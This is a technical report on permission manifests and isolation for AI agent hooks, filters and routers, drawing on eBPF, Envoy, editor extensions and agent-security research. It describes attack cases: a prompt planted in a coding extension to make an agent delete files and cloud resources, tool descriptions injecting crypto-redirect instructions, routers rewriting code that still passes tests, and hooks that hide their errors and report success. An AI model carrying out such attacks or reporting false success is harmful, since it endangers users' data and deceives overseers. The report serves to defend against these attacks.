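According to eBPF Docs' *eBPF on Linux*, each eBPF program has a type that determines where it can attach, what data it receives, and what its return value means. The return value might be the number of bytes of a packet to keep for one type, and a choice among dropping, accepting or redirecting the packet for another. The type also determines which helper functions the program can call. Helper functions are part of the kernel, and a program needs them for nearly anything beyond arithmetic and using its own small working memory.

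Before an eBPF program runs, a part of the Linux kernel called the verifier checks it. According to the kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier simulates the program's instructions along every possible path and tracks what each register, or storage slot, could contain. The kernel refuses to load the program if any path might read a field that the program's type doesn't allow or call a function that isn't on the type's list.

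Linux also restricts who can load each type of program. Since version 5.8, it has required one right to load a tracing program, which observes the kernel, and a different right to load a network program, which can redirect traffic. An agent framework could similarly let any user install a component that vetoes, but only an administrator install one that approves.

Linux later allowed eBPF programs to serve as security modules. These programs use LSM's hooks, but the verifier checks their code, which makes them much safer to load than the original modules. However, the verifier did not fully check their return values, which led to a series of faults.

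### A return value that crashed the kernel

One LSM hook runs when the kernel prepares to open a file. Before eBPF, modules returned only zero, to allow the operation, or a negative error code, but an eBPF program could return any number. Xu (2024), in *Fix kernel panic caused by bpf lsm return value*, reports that when a program returned a positive number, the kernel treated it as the memory address of a file and crashed.

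Xu considered having the kernel treat positive return values from this hook as zero, or having the verifier reject any program that might return a value outside the hook's valid range. Xu chose the verifier check because other hooks might have the same problem. The valid range became part of what a program's type allows.

In May 2026, Xu fixed the same gap in a related type of program, which sets its answer by calling a helper function instead of returning it. The original check covered only returned values. An agent framework that discards undeclared answers could easily have the same gap, because a Claude Code hook can return an answer in its output or signal a block through its exit code, and the framework must check both.

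BellSoft's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026) describes a later flaw in the range check itself. When an eBPF program reads a hook's return value into a register, the verifier records the range of values the register might hold. Suppose the register previously held 0 and the hook's valid return values run from −4095 to 0. The verifier should have replaced the old range with the new one, but it kept only the values common to both and treated the register as holding exactly 0. When the program ran, the register might hold −1, and an attacker could use the difference to reach out-of-bounds memory. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, while OSV's *CVE-2024-47703* (2024) lists the original crash at 5.5.

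The repair enforced a declaration more strictly but introduced a more dangerous bug than the one it fixed. This supports the worry that enforcement adds complexity to the part of the system everyone has to trust. However, the verifier has to predict everything a program might do, which is far harder than checking a hook's output against a short list after the hook returns it, as an agent framework could.

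### What the verifier doesn't catch

The verifier rejects some safe programs because its reasoning is imprecise, so researchers let programs carry a proof of their safety, which a small checker in the kernel confirms. *Keel* (2026) reports 13 previously unknown bugs in that checker too, some of which could let an attacker forge a proof and load an unsafe program. *Keel* replaces the checker with one proven correct in the proof language Lean.

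Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, collected records of eBPF vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2025 and found that the largest share concerned the runtime, where accepted programs run and use the kernel's functions and data, while fewer concerned the verifier. A component with a perfectly enforced list of permitted functions can still do damage through a bug in one of them.

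The verifier also can't check whether a program does its job properly. Using Claude Opus 4.6, *Heimdall* (2026), a system that translates eBPF programs into Rust, found nine bugs in real programs that the verifier had accepted. Developers have fixed eight. The worst was in a program that recorded file names. The program copied a fixed amount of memory for each name, however short the name was, and so passed about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory to ordinary software. The verifier had confirmed that the destination was large enough, but it couldn't tell where the name ended.

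Many systems therefore also limit who can load programs. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081* rates another verifier flaw as only moderate because Red Hat's version of Linux lets only the administrator use eBPF.

### Envoy's header rules and WebAssembly plugins

Envoy relays requests between programs. It can send parts of each request to an external processor, a separate program that may change the request or answer it directly. Envoy AI Gateway, which routes requests to language models, uses this feature.

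In Envoy's 2025 releases, the operator could choose which parts of a request the processor received, so a processor that needed only the headers never got the body. In a separate mode for observers, Envoy sent the data and continued without waiting for an answer. If a processor failed, Envoy rejected the request unless the operator had chosen otherwise.

The operator could also limit which headers the processor could change. By default, the processor could change most headers, but not those that give the request's host, scheme and method, or those that Envoy uses internally. This stopped some header changes from redirecting the request. The processor could still change the path, and it could ask Envoy to choose the destination again after a change. To prevent redirection, the operator had to disable this rerouting separately.

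When a processor tried to change a protected header, Envoy ignored the change and incremented a counter, unless the operator had configured it to reject the whole request. Ignoring the change keeps traffic moving but can hide a fault. If a processor is supposed to remove a password from a header and the rules forbid the removal, the request continues with the password in it. An undeclared rewrite should therefore stop the request when the component's rewrite protects something.

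These rules don't protect Envoy from its own bugs. A flaw fixed in March 2025 (CVE-2025-30157) could crash the proxy when it sent the external processor an error response that Envoy itself had generated, for example after a failed WebSocket connection attempt. The crash would have made every request through that proxy fail, regardless of the processor's declared role.

Envoy can also run plugins inside its own process as WebAssembly, a format for code that can interact with anything outside itself only through functions its host supplies. An operator can list the functions a plugin may use, such as reading headers or making web requests. This comes close to Miller and Shapiro's capability model.

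The feature was less developed than its design suggests. As of 2025, Envoy still described its WebAssembly support as experimental. An empty list of functions allowed all of them, the opposite of a fail-safe default. Envoy's developers had reserved a place for limits on each function's arguments but had not implemented any, so a plugin with permission to make web requests could make any request that Envoy's configuration supported. There seem to be no public figures on how many operators use the list, so the feature is better evidence that such limits are possible than that people want them.

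### Editor plugins with full rights

A manifest can be detailed and still limit very little. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, requires every extension to have a manifest listing the commands, menus, settings and languages it adds, and the events that start it. The editor reads this list so it can show a menu item without first loading the extension's code.

An editor extension's manifest lists its features but doesn't limit its code, which can do anything the editor can, including reading the user's files, using the network and starting other programs. An extension that declares only a colour theme and one command has the same access as one that manages remote servers, as long as both contain code. In one field, the extension's author states whether it is safe to use in a folder the user doesn't trust. The editor disables the extension there if the author answers no and runs it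 with full rights if the author answers yes, so the protection depends entirely on the author's judgement.

Obsidian, a note-taking program, has a shorter manifest for plugins, which gives details such as the plugin's name, version and author, and whether it works only on desktop computers. Obsidian's developers have acknowledged that they can't reliably restrict plugins to particular permissions, so a plugin inherits the program's access to files and the network. Obsidian keeps community plugins switched off until the user allows them.

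An attack in July 2025 showed how little an editor extension's manifest does to contain harmful code. Someone got a malicious prompt into a release of Amazon's coding assistant for Visual Studio Code, an extension with nearly a million installations, telling an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker didn't need to add anything to the manifest, because an extension can already start an agent with its safety prompts switched off. Amazon said a syntax error had kept the code from running.

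Agent plugins mostly resemble these editor extensions. An extension's author has a practical reason to fill in the manifest correctly, since a command missing from the list won't appear. LangChain's `can_jump_to` gives authors a similar reason to list a control-flow power.

### What agent frameworks could copy

| System | Observing | Refusing | Changing | If the interceptor fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
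| Kubernetes webhooks | No separate kind; a webhook receives the whole object | Either kind | Mutating kind only | Declared; rejects by default |
| Linux security modules | Some hooks can't affect the outcome | Most hooks | Not a general power | A bad module can crash the kernel |
| eBPF | Tracing types | Types whose return value can refuse | Some network types | The verifier tries to exclude crashes in advance |
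| Envoy external processors | A mode that doesn't wait for answers | By answering the request directly | Within the header rules | Declared; rejects by default |
| Visual Studio Code extensions | No limit | No limit | No limit | No declaration |

These systems are best at separating the power to refuse a request from the power to change it. Kubernetes does this simply, since its API server only has to check which of two lists a webhook is on. An agent framework could similarly run all the components that rewrite a call first, then pass the finished call to those that can only veto it. The veto components could still run in parallel, as Claude Code's hooks do now, so the rewriting stage would cause most of the extra delay.

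Limits on what an interceptor can observe are weaker. A webhook that checks one label on an object receives the whole object, which may include passwords if the webhook's rules cover objects that contain them. eBPF and Envoy do better because they can withhold particular fields or parts of a request. Such a limit would have kept the API keys out of LiteLLM's guardrail logs.

A declared failure mode is useful only if someone chooses it with the consequences in mind. In Kubernetes, the person who registers a webhook makes that choice, and knows better than the webhook's author whether an outage or a missed check would be worse. An agent's user could likewise choose the failure mode for a hook. Agents also face the deadlock risk, because a broken filter that blocks every file edit would stop the agent from repairing the filter. A person can still fix it from outside the agent, but an agent running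 unattended overnight would do no more work until morning.

How a framework should handle approvals remains an open question. Kubernetes webhooks can't give them, and Linux modules can only in limited cases. Developers have still built a wide range of security tools on both systems, so vetoes are evidently enough for a lot of security work. But people install approval hooks in coding agents because they are tired of answering prompts, and banning the hooks might lead them to turn off the prompts altogether. As a compromise, a framework could accept approvals only at a few specified points, much as Linux makes an exception for administrator rights.

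## Permission manifests built for agents

Several research groups published manifest designs for agent extensions in 2026, and some tested whether enforcing a manifest stops attacks. Most of the designs cover tool servers or skills, which take effect when the model chooses to use them. Hooks run whether or not the model chooses to use them, so only part of this evidence applies to hooks.

### AgentBound's limits on tool servers

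An MCP server on the user's machine usually runs with all the user's rights. In one known attack, a server that looks like a Google Maps tool assembles a second web address from character codes and sends its requests there. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that blocks this attack by letting each server contact only approved addresses.

Their list of capabilities began with 16 uses of agents described in earlier research. They matched each use to Android permissions, dropped the permissions that only make sense on a phone, merged others, and added some that desktop programs need, such as access to environment variables. The final list contains only resource powers: files, the operating system, the network, devices such as cameras, and a few extras such as the clipboard.

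A server gets its rights in two steps. Its manifest lists general capabilities, such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` for reading files. When the agent starts the server, the agent has to turn each capability into a permission for a specific resource, such as one folder or web address, and the user has to approve that permission. If the task is to document some code, for example, the user might let a file server read the source folder and write only to the README. If the agent requests anything outside the manifest, AgentBound stops the run.

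AgentBound runs each server in a container that holds only the approved folders and environment variables. A firewall blocks every address that isn't on the list. However, the container installs the server's package before the firewall rules take effect, so any code the package runs during installation could still use the network.

The researchers first wrote a server that stole the user's private SSH key. Without AgentBound, the theft succeeded. When AgentBound blocked network access, the server could read the key but not send it, and when AgentBound restricted file access, the server couldn't read the key. The researchers then tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks in eight, stopped some in a ninth, and failed against the other five.

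One of the five was a time server whose description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a certain address whenever the model used a separate wallet tool. The server did not violate its manifest, because it only gave the model text. Bühler and colleagues had excluded attacks that affect only the model's reasoning or output, such as replacing a tool's result with a fixed value. Two control-flow powers, adding context and substituting a result, were therefore outside the system's scope.

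AgentBound added less than a millisecond to each operation, but starting a server took roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds longer. The startup delay hardly matters for a server that starts once per session, but a command hook usually starts a new process each time its event occurs. Running a formatter in a new container after each of 200 edits would add roughly 18 to 86 seconds in total. A framework could avoid most of this delay by keeping one container running all session.

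### SkillGuard's limits on skills

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to skills. Each entry in a skill's manifest lists a capability and whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. An entry can also include limits, such as access only to the project folder. These limits still apply if the user approves something for the whole session.

The permissions fall into eight groups, seven of which mostly cover resources such as storage, the network and secrets. The eighth covers actions in the scaffolding, including calling tools, starting subagents, loading text into the model's context, and changing the agent's own permission settings. One of its permissions, `INSTALL_HOOK`, determines whether a skill may install a hook but doesn't limit what the hook may do afterwards.

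Pan and colleagues also checked whether their list was broad enough for real skills. In 1,260 skills from a public marketplace, they recorded 1,408 mentions of things a skill tells the agent to act on, and the list covered all but one. None of the mentions concerned permission settings or hooks. But they counted only explicit instructions to the agent, so they may have missed hooks that a skill registers in its header.

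SkillGuard itself runs as a set of hooks. Before each tool call, it maps the call to a capability and checks that against the manifest. For shell commands, a small second agent reads the command and any scripts it would run to work out what they need. In one test, an attacker had added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents, whose script would send the document to the attacker's server. The skill's manifest didn't include sending data to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

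The tests used 50 skills, each with a malicious instruction in two versions, one blended into the skill's text and one inserted bluntly. Three agents, all using small models, ran both versions with SkillGuard off and on.

| Agent | Blended attacks that succeeded, off → on | Blunt attacks that succeeded, off → on | Legitimate tasks completed, off → on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini CLI | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
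| Codex | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |

Successful attacks fell from 108 to 58 out of 300, which is useful but leaves more than half. Many of the remaining attacks used permissions the skill needed anyway. For example, an email skill must be able to send email, so SkillGuard couldn't stop it from forwarding the whole inbox to an outsider. Pan and colleagues suggest listing permitted web addresses, which would help in some cases, but not when an attack changes the wording of a document the skill is supposed to edit.

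The tests approved every request that a manifest declared, so a careful user might have stopped more attacks, though the Android studies give little reason to expect careful users. But the numbers may overstate the protection manifests would give in practice, because two researchers wrote each one by hand after studying the harmless version of the skill, which is probably more care than most authors would take.

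SkillGuard checks only the model's tool calls, so a hook a skill installed would run unchecked. SkillGuard is also a filter with power over every tool call, but it has no manifest of its own. If it crashed in Claude Code with the default settings, the tool call it was checking would go ahead.

### AgentKernel's signed limits

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose an operating-system layer for agents in which permissions can only shrink as they pass from one person or program to the next. The developer declares the most an agent may ever do, the operator who deploys it grants some of that, and the software narrows the result to suit the current task. The agent gets only what all three allow:

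```
effective = developer ∩ operator ∩ context
```

Suppose the developer allows reading and writing files, the operator allows reading files and running shell commands, and the task calls for reading files. The agent may then only read files. The operator's permission for shell commands has no effect because the developer didn't allow them. A cryptographic signature protects each limit, so a later mistake in the settings can't widen it. A subagent gets a signed subset of its parent's permissions.

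This would suit hooks well. If a hook's author signed a limit of "may veto shell commands", an administrator's careless setting couldn't let the hook approve them. But Zou and colleagues also take the intersection when several skills work together. If one skill only reads files and another only uses the network, they share no permissions, so neither could do its job. The rule makes sense when several people limit one component, but components that work side by side need separate limits.

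AgentKernel's manifests cover tools and skills, while its own filters, some of which rely on language models, are in the part of the system that everyone has to trust. Zou and colleagues have so far only argued for the design. They have postponed formal proofs and describe measurements of its speed and security under realistic work as pending. They also leave open how to check that a tool's manifest matches its code.

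### A template and its caution

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers, mostly on agent security, and found that the systems those papers evaluated largely lacked permission manifests. Its appendix includes an example manifest for an MCP file server. The manifest limits the server's two operations, reading and writing, to a workspace folder, expires after an hour or 100 calls, and carries the publisher's signature.

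The researchers warn that the example is "illustrative, not prescriptive", and that a real version would need a formal specification, a security analysis and tests. The caution is justified because the example's pattern for file paths accepts anything that starts with `./`, including `./../`, the usual way to reach files outside a folder. Safety then depends on the separate folder limit, or on a policy rule that they give in another example.

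The limit on the number of calls is worth copying for control-flow powers. A hook that approves harmless commands could be limited to 50 approvals an hour, which would at least cap the damage if someone took it over. The template has no entry for this because it covers only what the file server's own operations may do.

### The missing manifest for hooks

No research prototype yet seems to have a manifest that limits what a hook, filter or router may do to the agent's loop, although an unpublished or commercial one could well exist.

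| Design | What the manifest governs | Entry that reaches the scaffolding | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentBound | MCP servers | None | Tests with 15 malicious or vulnerable servers |
| SkillGuard | Skills | Installing hooks, starting subagents, changing permission settings | Tests with 50 skills in three agents |
| AgentKernel | Tools and skills | None for its own filters | Argument only |
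| *Clawed and Dangerous* template | An MCP server | None | Example only |

In *AgenticOS* (2026), an agent has only the powers its manifest lists, and it has no interface for calling any others. The manifest also lists the model sessions the agent may use and how long a provider may keep the data. Applied to a router, those entries would limit where it could send a request, but *AgenticOS* applies them to the agent as a whole.

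*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a system with separate hooks for scheduling, which keep the record of tasks, and for permissions, which decide on tool calls. The system looks up each hook's code by host program and event, as Claude Code's hooks do. If one piece of code fails, the system skips it and runs the rest, so a crash in a permission rule removes that rule's protection.

Joshi's principle for the whole permission layer is that files written by others should "never quietly add power". To apply this to a plugin's hooks, a framework needs a list of their current powers so that it can tell what an update has added.

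The results for tool servers should apply fairly well to hooks' resource powers. The operating system can restrict a process whether the model or the scaffolding started it, so a container like AgentBound's could stop a formatter from accessing the network. This works only for hooks that run as separate programs, which excludes Claude Code's mods and most middleware.

There is almost no direct evidence about control flow. A container doesn't stop a hook from returning "allow". SkillGuard's success rates don't apply to malicious hooks, because its attacks needed the model's cooperation and such hooks often don't.

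### Writing manifests automatically

Each server needs a manifest, and manifest authors often get permissions wrong. Bühler and colleagues had AI models write manifests for 296 popular MCP servers. GPT-5-mini read each server's code and documentation and produced five drafts, which GPT-5 merged into one manifest. The team did this once with its own list of capabilities and once with Android's, for a total of $99.25.

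They report that 80.9% of the manifests were correct, but this figure is based on very few answers. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, and about three-quarters never replied. Their percentages imply that, of the developers who replied, 17 accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it, and the rest were still discussing it. Even if the 21 who decided were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 95%.

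The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers, and the generated ones matched on 96.4% of entries. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a typical server needs only about three of the 17 capabilities they compared, so an empty manifest would match on roughly 80%. Exact matches are a more useful measure, and 28 of the 48 generated manifests were identical to the human ones.

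Of the 29 mismatches, 23 were capabilities that the AI had left out and 6 were ones it had added. The developers complained only about the additions. One pointed out that the server never read local files, and another wanted access limited to particular environment variables. Extra capabilities give an attacker more to exploit, but missing ones can stop the server from working. Pan and colleagues suggest that gaps in the manifests may explain why Codex completed fewer legitimate tasks in SkillGuard's tests.

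A program can also learn permissions from an agent's past behavior. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) presents AgentWarden, which uses logs of past sessions to decide which tools to offer for each type of task. In 100 test tasks, the agent used about one tool per task. It had an average of 13 tools to choose from without AgentWarden, 5.8 with hand-written rules and 4.5 with the learned policy, so most of the benefit came from having any limits at all.

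AgentWarden's training shows how a designer has to weigh offering unneeded tools against withholding needed ones. AgentWarden scores one point when the agent completes a task, loses up to 0.3 points for offering tools that go unused, and loses five points for each call that a separate safety filter blocks. If a task uses one of five tools, removing one of the others reduces the penalty by only 0.015 points. Ignoring blocked calls, removal therefore raises the expected score only if fewer than 1.5% of such tasks need that tool. A designer who wanted tighter permissions would have to accept more failed tasks.

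The safety filter also made mistakes, blocking about 22 harmless file writes in a test of 500 tasks. Sidik and Rokach blame training data in which one kind of example greatly outnumbered the other. Offering fewer tools did little against instructions hidden in emails and files, which succeeded in 88.9% of 949 attempts, compared with 90.3% without AgentWarden.

Learning permissions from observed behaviour would work especially badly for security filters, because they rarely have to act. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a program records how a filter handles 500 commands. There is about a 61% chance that the filter blocks none of them, in which case the program would wrongly omit the veto from the filter's permissions. Reading the filter's code, or testing it with dangerous commands, would avoid this mistake.

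Omitting a control-flow power from a manifest can also be the more dangerous error. A formatter whose manifest omits a folder leaves some files unformatted, and the user notices. But if a filter's manifest omits the power to veto and the framework discards undeclared answers, `rm -rf` runs even though the filter tried to block it. A framework should therefore treat an undeclared veto as a fault, hold the command and tell the user. It can safely ignore an undeclared approval, because the command then goes to the ordinary permission check.

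## A declaration worked through and tested against the failures

A manifest for a scaffolding component has to cover its events, its control-flow and resource powers, its place in the execution order, and what happens if it fails. The three manifests below cover these for a hook that logs shell commands, a filter that checks those commands, and a router that picks a model. They are an example, not a proposed standard, and no current framework would parse them.

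### Three example manifests

```
name: command-log
events: [before_shell_command]
receives: [command, verdict]
control_flow: [observe]
resources: append to ~/agent-logs/commands.txt
on_failure: continue
position: observe
```

```
name: shell-filter
events: [before_shell_command]
receives: [command]
control_flow:
  veto:
    reasons: [recursive_delete, cannot_parse]
    limit: 3 per user message
  rewrite:
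    no_scripts: insert "--ignore-scripts" after "npm install"
resources: none
on_failure: block
position: [change, veto]
```

```
name: model-router
events: [before_model_request]
receives: [task_summary]
control_flow:
  redirect: [small-model, large-model]
resources: none
on_failure: large-model
position: route
```

The filter can veto a command for one of two fixed reasons. It can also add `--ignore-scripts` to an npm installation, which stops the new packages from running their scripts during installation. It does this by returning the name `no_scripts`. The scaffolding then inserts the flag, so the filter never edits the command itself.

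The `position` line refers to four stages, which run in the order route, change, veto, observe. The filter runs in both the change and veto stages, so it inspects the final version of a command after any changes by other components. The logging hook runs even if the filter vetoes the command, because a log of dangerous commands should include the refused ones. The ordinary permission check comes after all four stages.

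None of the three components can approve a command. A user tired of approval prompts can write a permission rule that allows, say, `npm test`. Unlike a hook, a rule doesn't change when a plugin's author publishes an update.

At the third veto, the scaffolding halts the agent and calls the user. The veto count resets only when the user sends a new message. Claude Code has a similar cap for hooks that refuse to let the agent stop, ending the turn after eight refusals in a row. But according to Anthropic, that count resets whenever the model calls a tool. A hook that keeps sending the model back to rerun a failing test might therefore never reach the cap.

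A component's author only suggests its failure mode. A company that must keep a complete record of commands could change the logging hook's setting to `block`.

### Enforcing the manifests

When the scaffolding loads a component, it checks the manifest. It rejects unknown entries, so a misspelled power causes an error instead of being silently ignored, and it rejects powers that make no sense at the chosen event, such as a veto after a command has run. The user or an administrator then accepts some or all of the requested powers. The scaffolding saves the accepted powers in a separate file that neither the components nor the agent's tools can change, and from then on it uses only this file to determine what the component may do.

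Each component runs in its own confined process, with no network access, no environment variables and no way to open files. The logging hook has to write to its log, so the scaffolding opens the log for appending and passes it to the hook. The agent's tools can't read the log, so the log's text can't reach the model.

When an event occurs, the component receives only the fields listed under `receives`. The filter gets the text of one command, without the conversation or any request headers.

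The scaffolding then checks every field of the component's answer:

```
for field in answer:
    if field in allowed[component][stage]:
        accept(field)
    elif field == "veto":
        hold(call)
        tell_user(component)
    else:
        record_discarded(component, field)
```

An undeclared veto puts the command on hold, and the scaffolding discards any other undeclared field. If the filter returns neither a valid "pass" nor a veto, its failure mode applies and the command doesn't run.

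A hook should have only one way to return a decision. Anthropic notes that when a Claude Code hook exits with an error code, the decision it printed may still take effect. A check that skipped the output of failed runs would miss that decision.

Combining the verdicts is simple because no component can approve. One veto stops the command, whatever the others return. For every change to a command, the scaffolding records the old text, the new text, and the name and version of the component that requested the change.

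When an update arrives, the scaffolding compares the update's manifest with the accepted powers, entry by entry. If the update requests nothing new, it runs under the old limits. If it requests more, the scaffolding suspends the component and asks the user.

When a filter is suspended, its failure mode should apply, which here blocks all shell commands until the user decides. Suspension must not simply remove the filter from the loop, because an attacker who controlled its updates could then switch it off by requesting an absurd power. A less disruptive option is to run the old version in the meantime, provided the update doesn't fix a serious flaw.

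### One command through all three components

Suppose a user types "add the dayjs library and run the tests". The scaffolding sends the router a short summary of the task, and the router returns `small-model`. That name is on the list, so the scaffolding itself sends the conversation to the small model. The model replies with a request to run `npm install dayjs`.

In the change stage, the filter receives this command and returns `no_scripts`. The scaffolding changes the command to `npm install --ignore-scripts dayjs` and records the filter as the source of the change. In the veto stage, the filter receives the new command and returns "pass".

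The logging hook then receives the command and the filter's verdict. It writes a line to its log and returns `"decision": "allow"`, perhaps because its author copied a template and took "allow" to mean "no objection". The observe stage accepts no answers, so the scaffolding discards the approval and records the attempt. The command then goes to the permission check, which has no rule for npm installations, so it asks the user. The prompt shows the final command and names the filter as the source of the extra text.

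In Claude Code, the same answer from an ordinary hook would normally have let the installation run without a prompt. The user would have had no reason to suspect that a logging hook had approved it.

If the model had proposed `rm -rf build` instead, the filter would have returned a veto with the reason `recursive_delete`. The model would have received a fixed sentence for that reason, and the log would have recorded the refusal.

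### What the manifests would have changed

The table applies the example to documented failures of hooks, filters and routers. Nobody has run these manifests, so the marks are predictions. They assume that each component had a manifest as narrow as its job allowed, and that the scaffolding enforced it, or the gateway did if the component ran inside one.

| Failure | Mark | Protection that matters | Reason |
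| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A filter approved every command it didn't block | Prevented | Control-flow limit | The scaffolding discards the approval |
| Hooks returned "defer" and tool calls stalled | Prevented, if "defer" was the cause | Control-flow limit | The scaffolding discards the undeclared answer |
| Commands ran because a filter's answer was late or unreadable | Prevented | Failure mode | The filter fails closed |
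| Guardrails and a monitoring component copied API keys into logs | Prevented | Limit on data | The components never receive the keys |
| A router moved instructions and raised customers' bills | Limited | Control-flow limit | The example router can't do this, but a router that translates formats must rewrite |
| A router's retries filled its memory | Limited | Control-flow limit | A cap on retries would have kept the record small |
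| Hooks that could only add text misled the model | Limited | Control-flow limit | No component in the example may add text, but some others need to |
| A downloaded project's hook started a program | Limited | Process confinement | The attacker also writes the manifest, and the user may accept it |
| A plugin update added harmful hooks | Limited | Process confinement | The user may accept the new request |
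| Flaws let gateway users take control of the server | Limited | Process confinement | Guardrail code would run outside the gateway's process, but other flaws remain |
| Agents installed plugin code that differed from the reviewed version | Limited | Process confinement; an integrity check would prevent it | The new code keeps the old limits |
| Attackers published poisoned releases of LiteLLM | Limited | Process confinement and pinned versions | A gateway still needs its provider keys and the network |
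| A gateway or remote router forged the model's tool calls | Untouched | Response signing | The client can't recognise a forged call |
| A hook hid its own errors and reported success | Untouched | Testing | A false "pass" looks like a real one |
| A router rejected a valid model or chose the wrong account | Untouched | Testing | The router made a bad choice within its powers |
| Project settings started servers or redirected requests before the user agreed | Untouched | A fix to the loader | The settings did this without any component |
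| A stolen token let an attacker publish a release | Untouched | Narrower tokens | The token belonged to a release system, outside the agent |
| Outsiders tried to extract gateways' master keys | Untouched | A patch | The flaw was in the gateway's own code |

The example declaration fully prevents only four of the 18 failures, and all four were honest mistakes. Limits on answers and data can stop such mistakes even if the component runs in the agent's own process. These limits take little work to add, so a framework could adopt them before it can confine components.

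Attacks are different because a hostile hook can use either its answers or its access to files, whichever is left open. Stopping it therefore takes both control-flow limits and process confinement.

A code integrity check would have stopped the substituted plugins that AIR reported, but it does less against a poisoned release, which comes from the publisher's real account. If someone had pinned the poisoned LiteLLM version, the code they received would have matched the pin and passed the check.

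### Signing for remote routers

The example router never handles the conversation. A company that needs a remote gateway can't rely on a manifest this way, and has to check whether the model wrote the command that arrives.

In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show why testing the agent's work isn't enough. They simulated a router that altered a model's bug fixes for Django, a web framework. In 69.0% of cases, the altered fix was insecure but still passed the public tests. The router also had the same model rewrite the surrounding explanation, so the style didn't reveal the change.

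Their defence, like the one Liu and colleagues proposed, has the model provider sign the parts of a reply that the agent will execute. A small program on the user's machine checks the signature before the agent acts. Signing the whole reply would be simpler, but honest routers often reformat messages, and each harmless change would make the program reject the reply. The program also requires a signature on every reply from a route known to use signatures, so a router can't just remove it.

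In tests on a widely used gateway, the scheme rejected every altered reply and no unaltered ones, and added 0.0167% to the model's response time. The main obstacle is that providers have to take part. The signature also leaves the model's explanation unprotected, so unless the user adds the scheme's optional encryption, a router could change what a person reads before approving a command.

Signing and local filters can work together if the scaffolding checks the signature before the change stage. The signature then establishes what the model proposed, and the scaffolding's record shows what each filter changed.

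### Where the example is weak

The filter's rewrite is about as narrow as possible, but it can still do harm. Some npm packages must compile part of their code during installation. With `--ignore-scripts`, their installation appears to succeed but the program fails later, and the model may then look for the bug in the wrong place. The filter could also request the insertion in `git commit -m "Explain npm install"`, and the scaffolding would then change the commit message. The manifest permits both mistakes, but the user can at least identify the component responsible from the record of changes.

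A filter that needs to rewrite commands more broadly is much riskier, because it could turn an installation into any other command the permission rules accept. The example filter also receives only the command's text, so it can't check a script that the command would run.

The power to add context is the hardest to limit. None of the three components has it, but many useful hooks do, such as one that reminds the model which package manager a project uses. Anthropic advises writing such text as plain facts, because text that resembles a system command can trigger the model's defences against injected instructions, and the model then shows the text to the user. An attacker can follow the same advice and write "This project's packages come from packages.example.net". If the model relies on that statement, the next installation may come from the attacker's server.

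A manifest could require a template, such as "This project uses {npm, pnpm or yarn}", and let the hook choose one of the three words. This works for reminders with few possible values, but not for a hook that reports test failures, because nobody can know the text of those failures in advance.

These protections also depend on the code that reads the manifests, starts the processes and checks the answers. The answer check is a few lines long, so a person can review it properly, but confinement relies on far more code. Bühler and colleagues list AgentBound's trusted components as Docker, the Linux kernel features that isolate its containers, and the PyPI and Node.js runtimes. An attacker with a working exploit for Docker could get past all of AgentBound's limits. They suggest adding a Linux security module as another barrier, which helps but adds more code that must be trusted.

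### What confinement costs

Delay matters for the filter and the router because the agent has to wait for them. The scaffolding can run the logging hook without waiting for it. If the agent makes one tool call per model request, the example adds three waits to each call, two for the filter and one for the router.

In Bühler and colleagues' tests, containers added 90 to 430 milliseconds to startup. A small map server on a Mac, for example, started in 79 milliseconds without a container and 237 with one. Starting a new container for each wait would therefore delay every tool call by about 0.3 to 1.3 seconds. Containers kept open for the whole session would probably add only a millisecond or two.

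However, keeping a component running between calls creates a security risk, because the component can remember earlier calls. One of the malicious routers that Liu and colleagues found behaved normally for its first 50 requests. A filter that restarts for each call and has nowhere to save data can't do this, because it can't keep track of how many requests it has handled.

Lighter forms of isolation make fresh starts practical. *Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* (2025) describes a cloud system that creates a new sandbox for every function call. The table gives the system's average start times on standard Linux and the time three starts would add to a tool call.

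| Isolation | One start | Three starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate process | 0.54 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Very small virtual machine | 0.22 ms | 0.7 ms |
| WebAssembly, translated to Rust in advance | 0.11 ms | 0.3 ms |

These times are for a tiny compiled function that multiplied two numbers. A hook written in Python or JavaScript also has to start its interpreter, which would probably take much longer than creating the sandbox. The process version ended any function that tried to call the operating system, which suits the example filter because it only has to read a command and return a word.

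WebAssembly doesn't always start this fast. The same researchers measured a start time of 9.1 milliseconds for Microsoft's Hyperlight Wasm, which runs WebAssembly inside a small virtual machine. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) found that the WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime started simple functions fastest but took longer as the code became more complex. *Kirin* (2026) found that WebAssembly's slowest starts were five times faster than those of Docker containers.

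WebAssembly runs faster when the user compiles it in advance. *Lumos* (2025) found that compiled WebAssembly took at most about 1.1 times as long as a container, while interpreted WebAssembly was up to 55 times slower. Access to files and other system functions also slows WebAssembly down, according to *Roadrunner* (2025). The example filter and router need no such access, so they are close to the best case.

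Memory is a smaller concern. *Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (2026) tested a small program that helps control a mobile phone network. The program used 9.7 megabytes without isolation and roughly 30 in either a container or WebAssembly. Its processor use rose by 65% in the container and 29% in WebAssembly. At 30 megabytes each, 30 hooks would need about 900 megabytes if they all stayed open at once, which is another reason to start short-lived filters only when needed.
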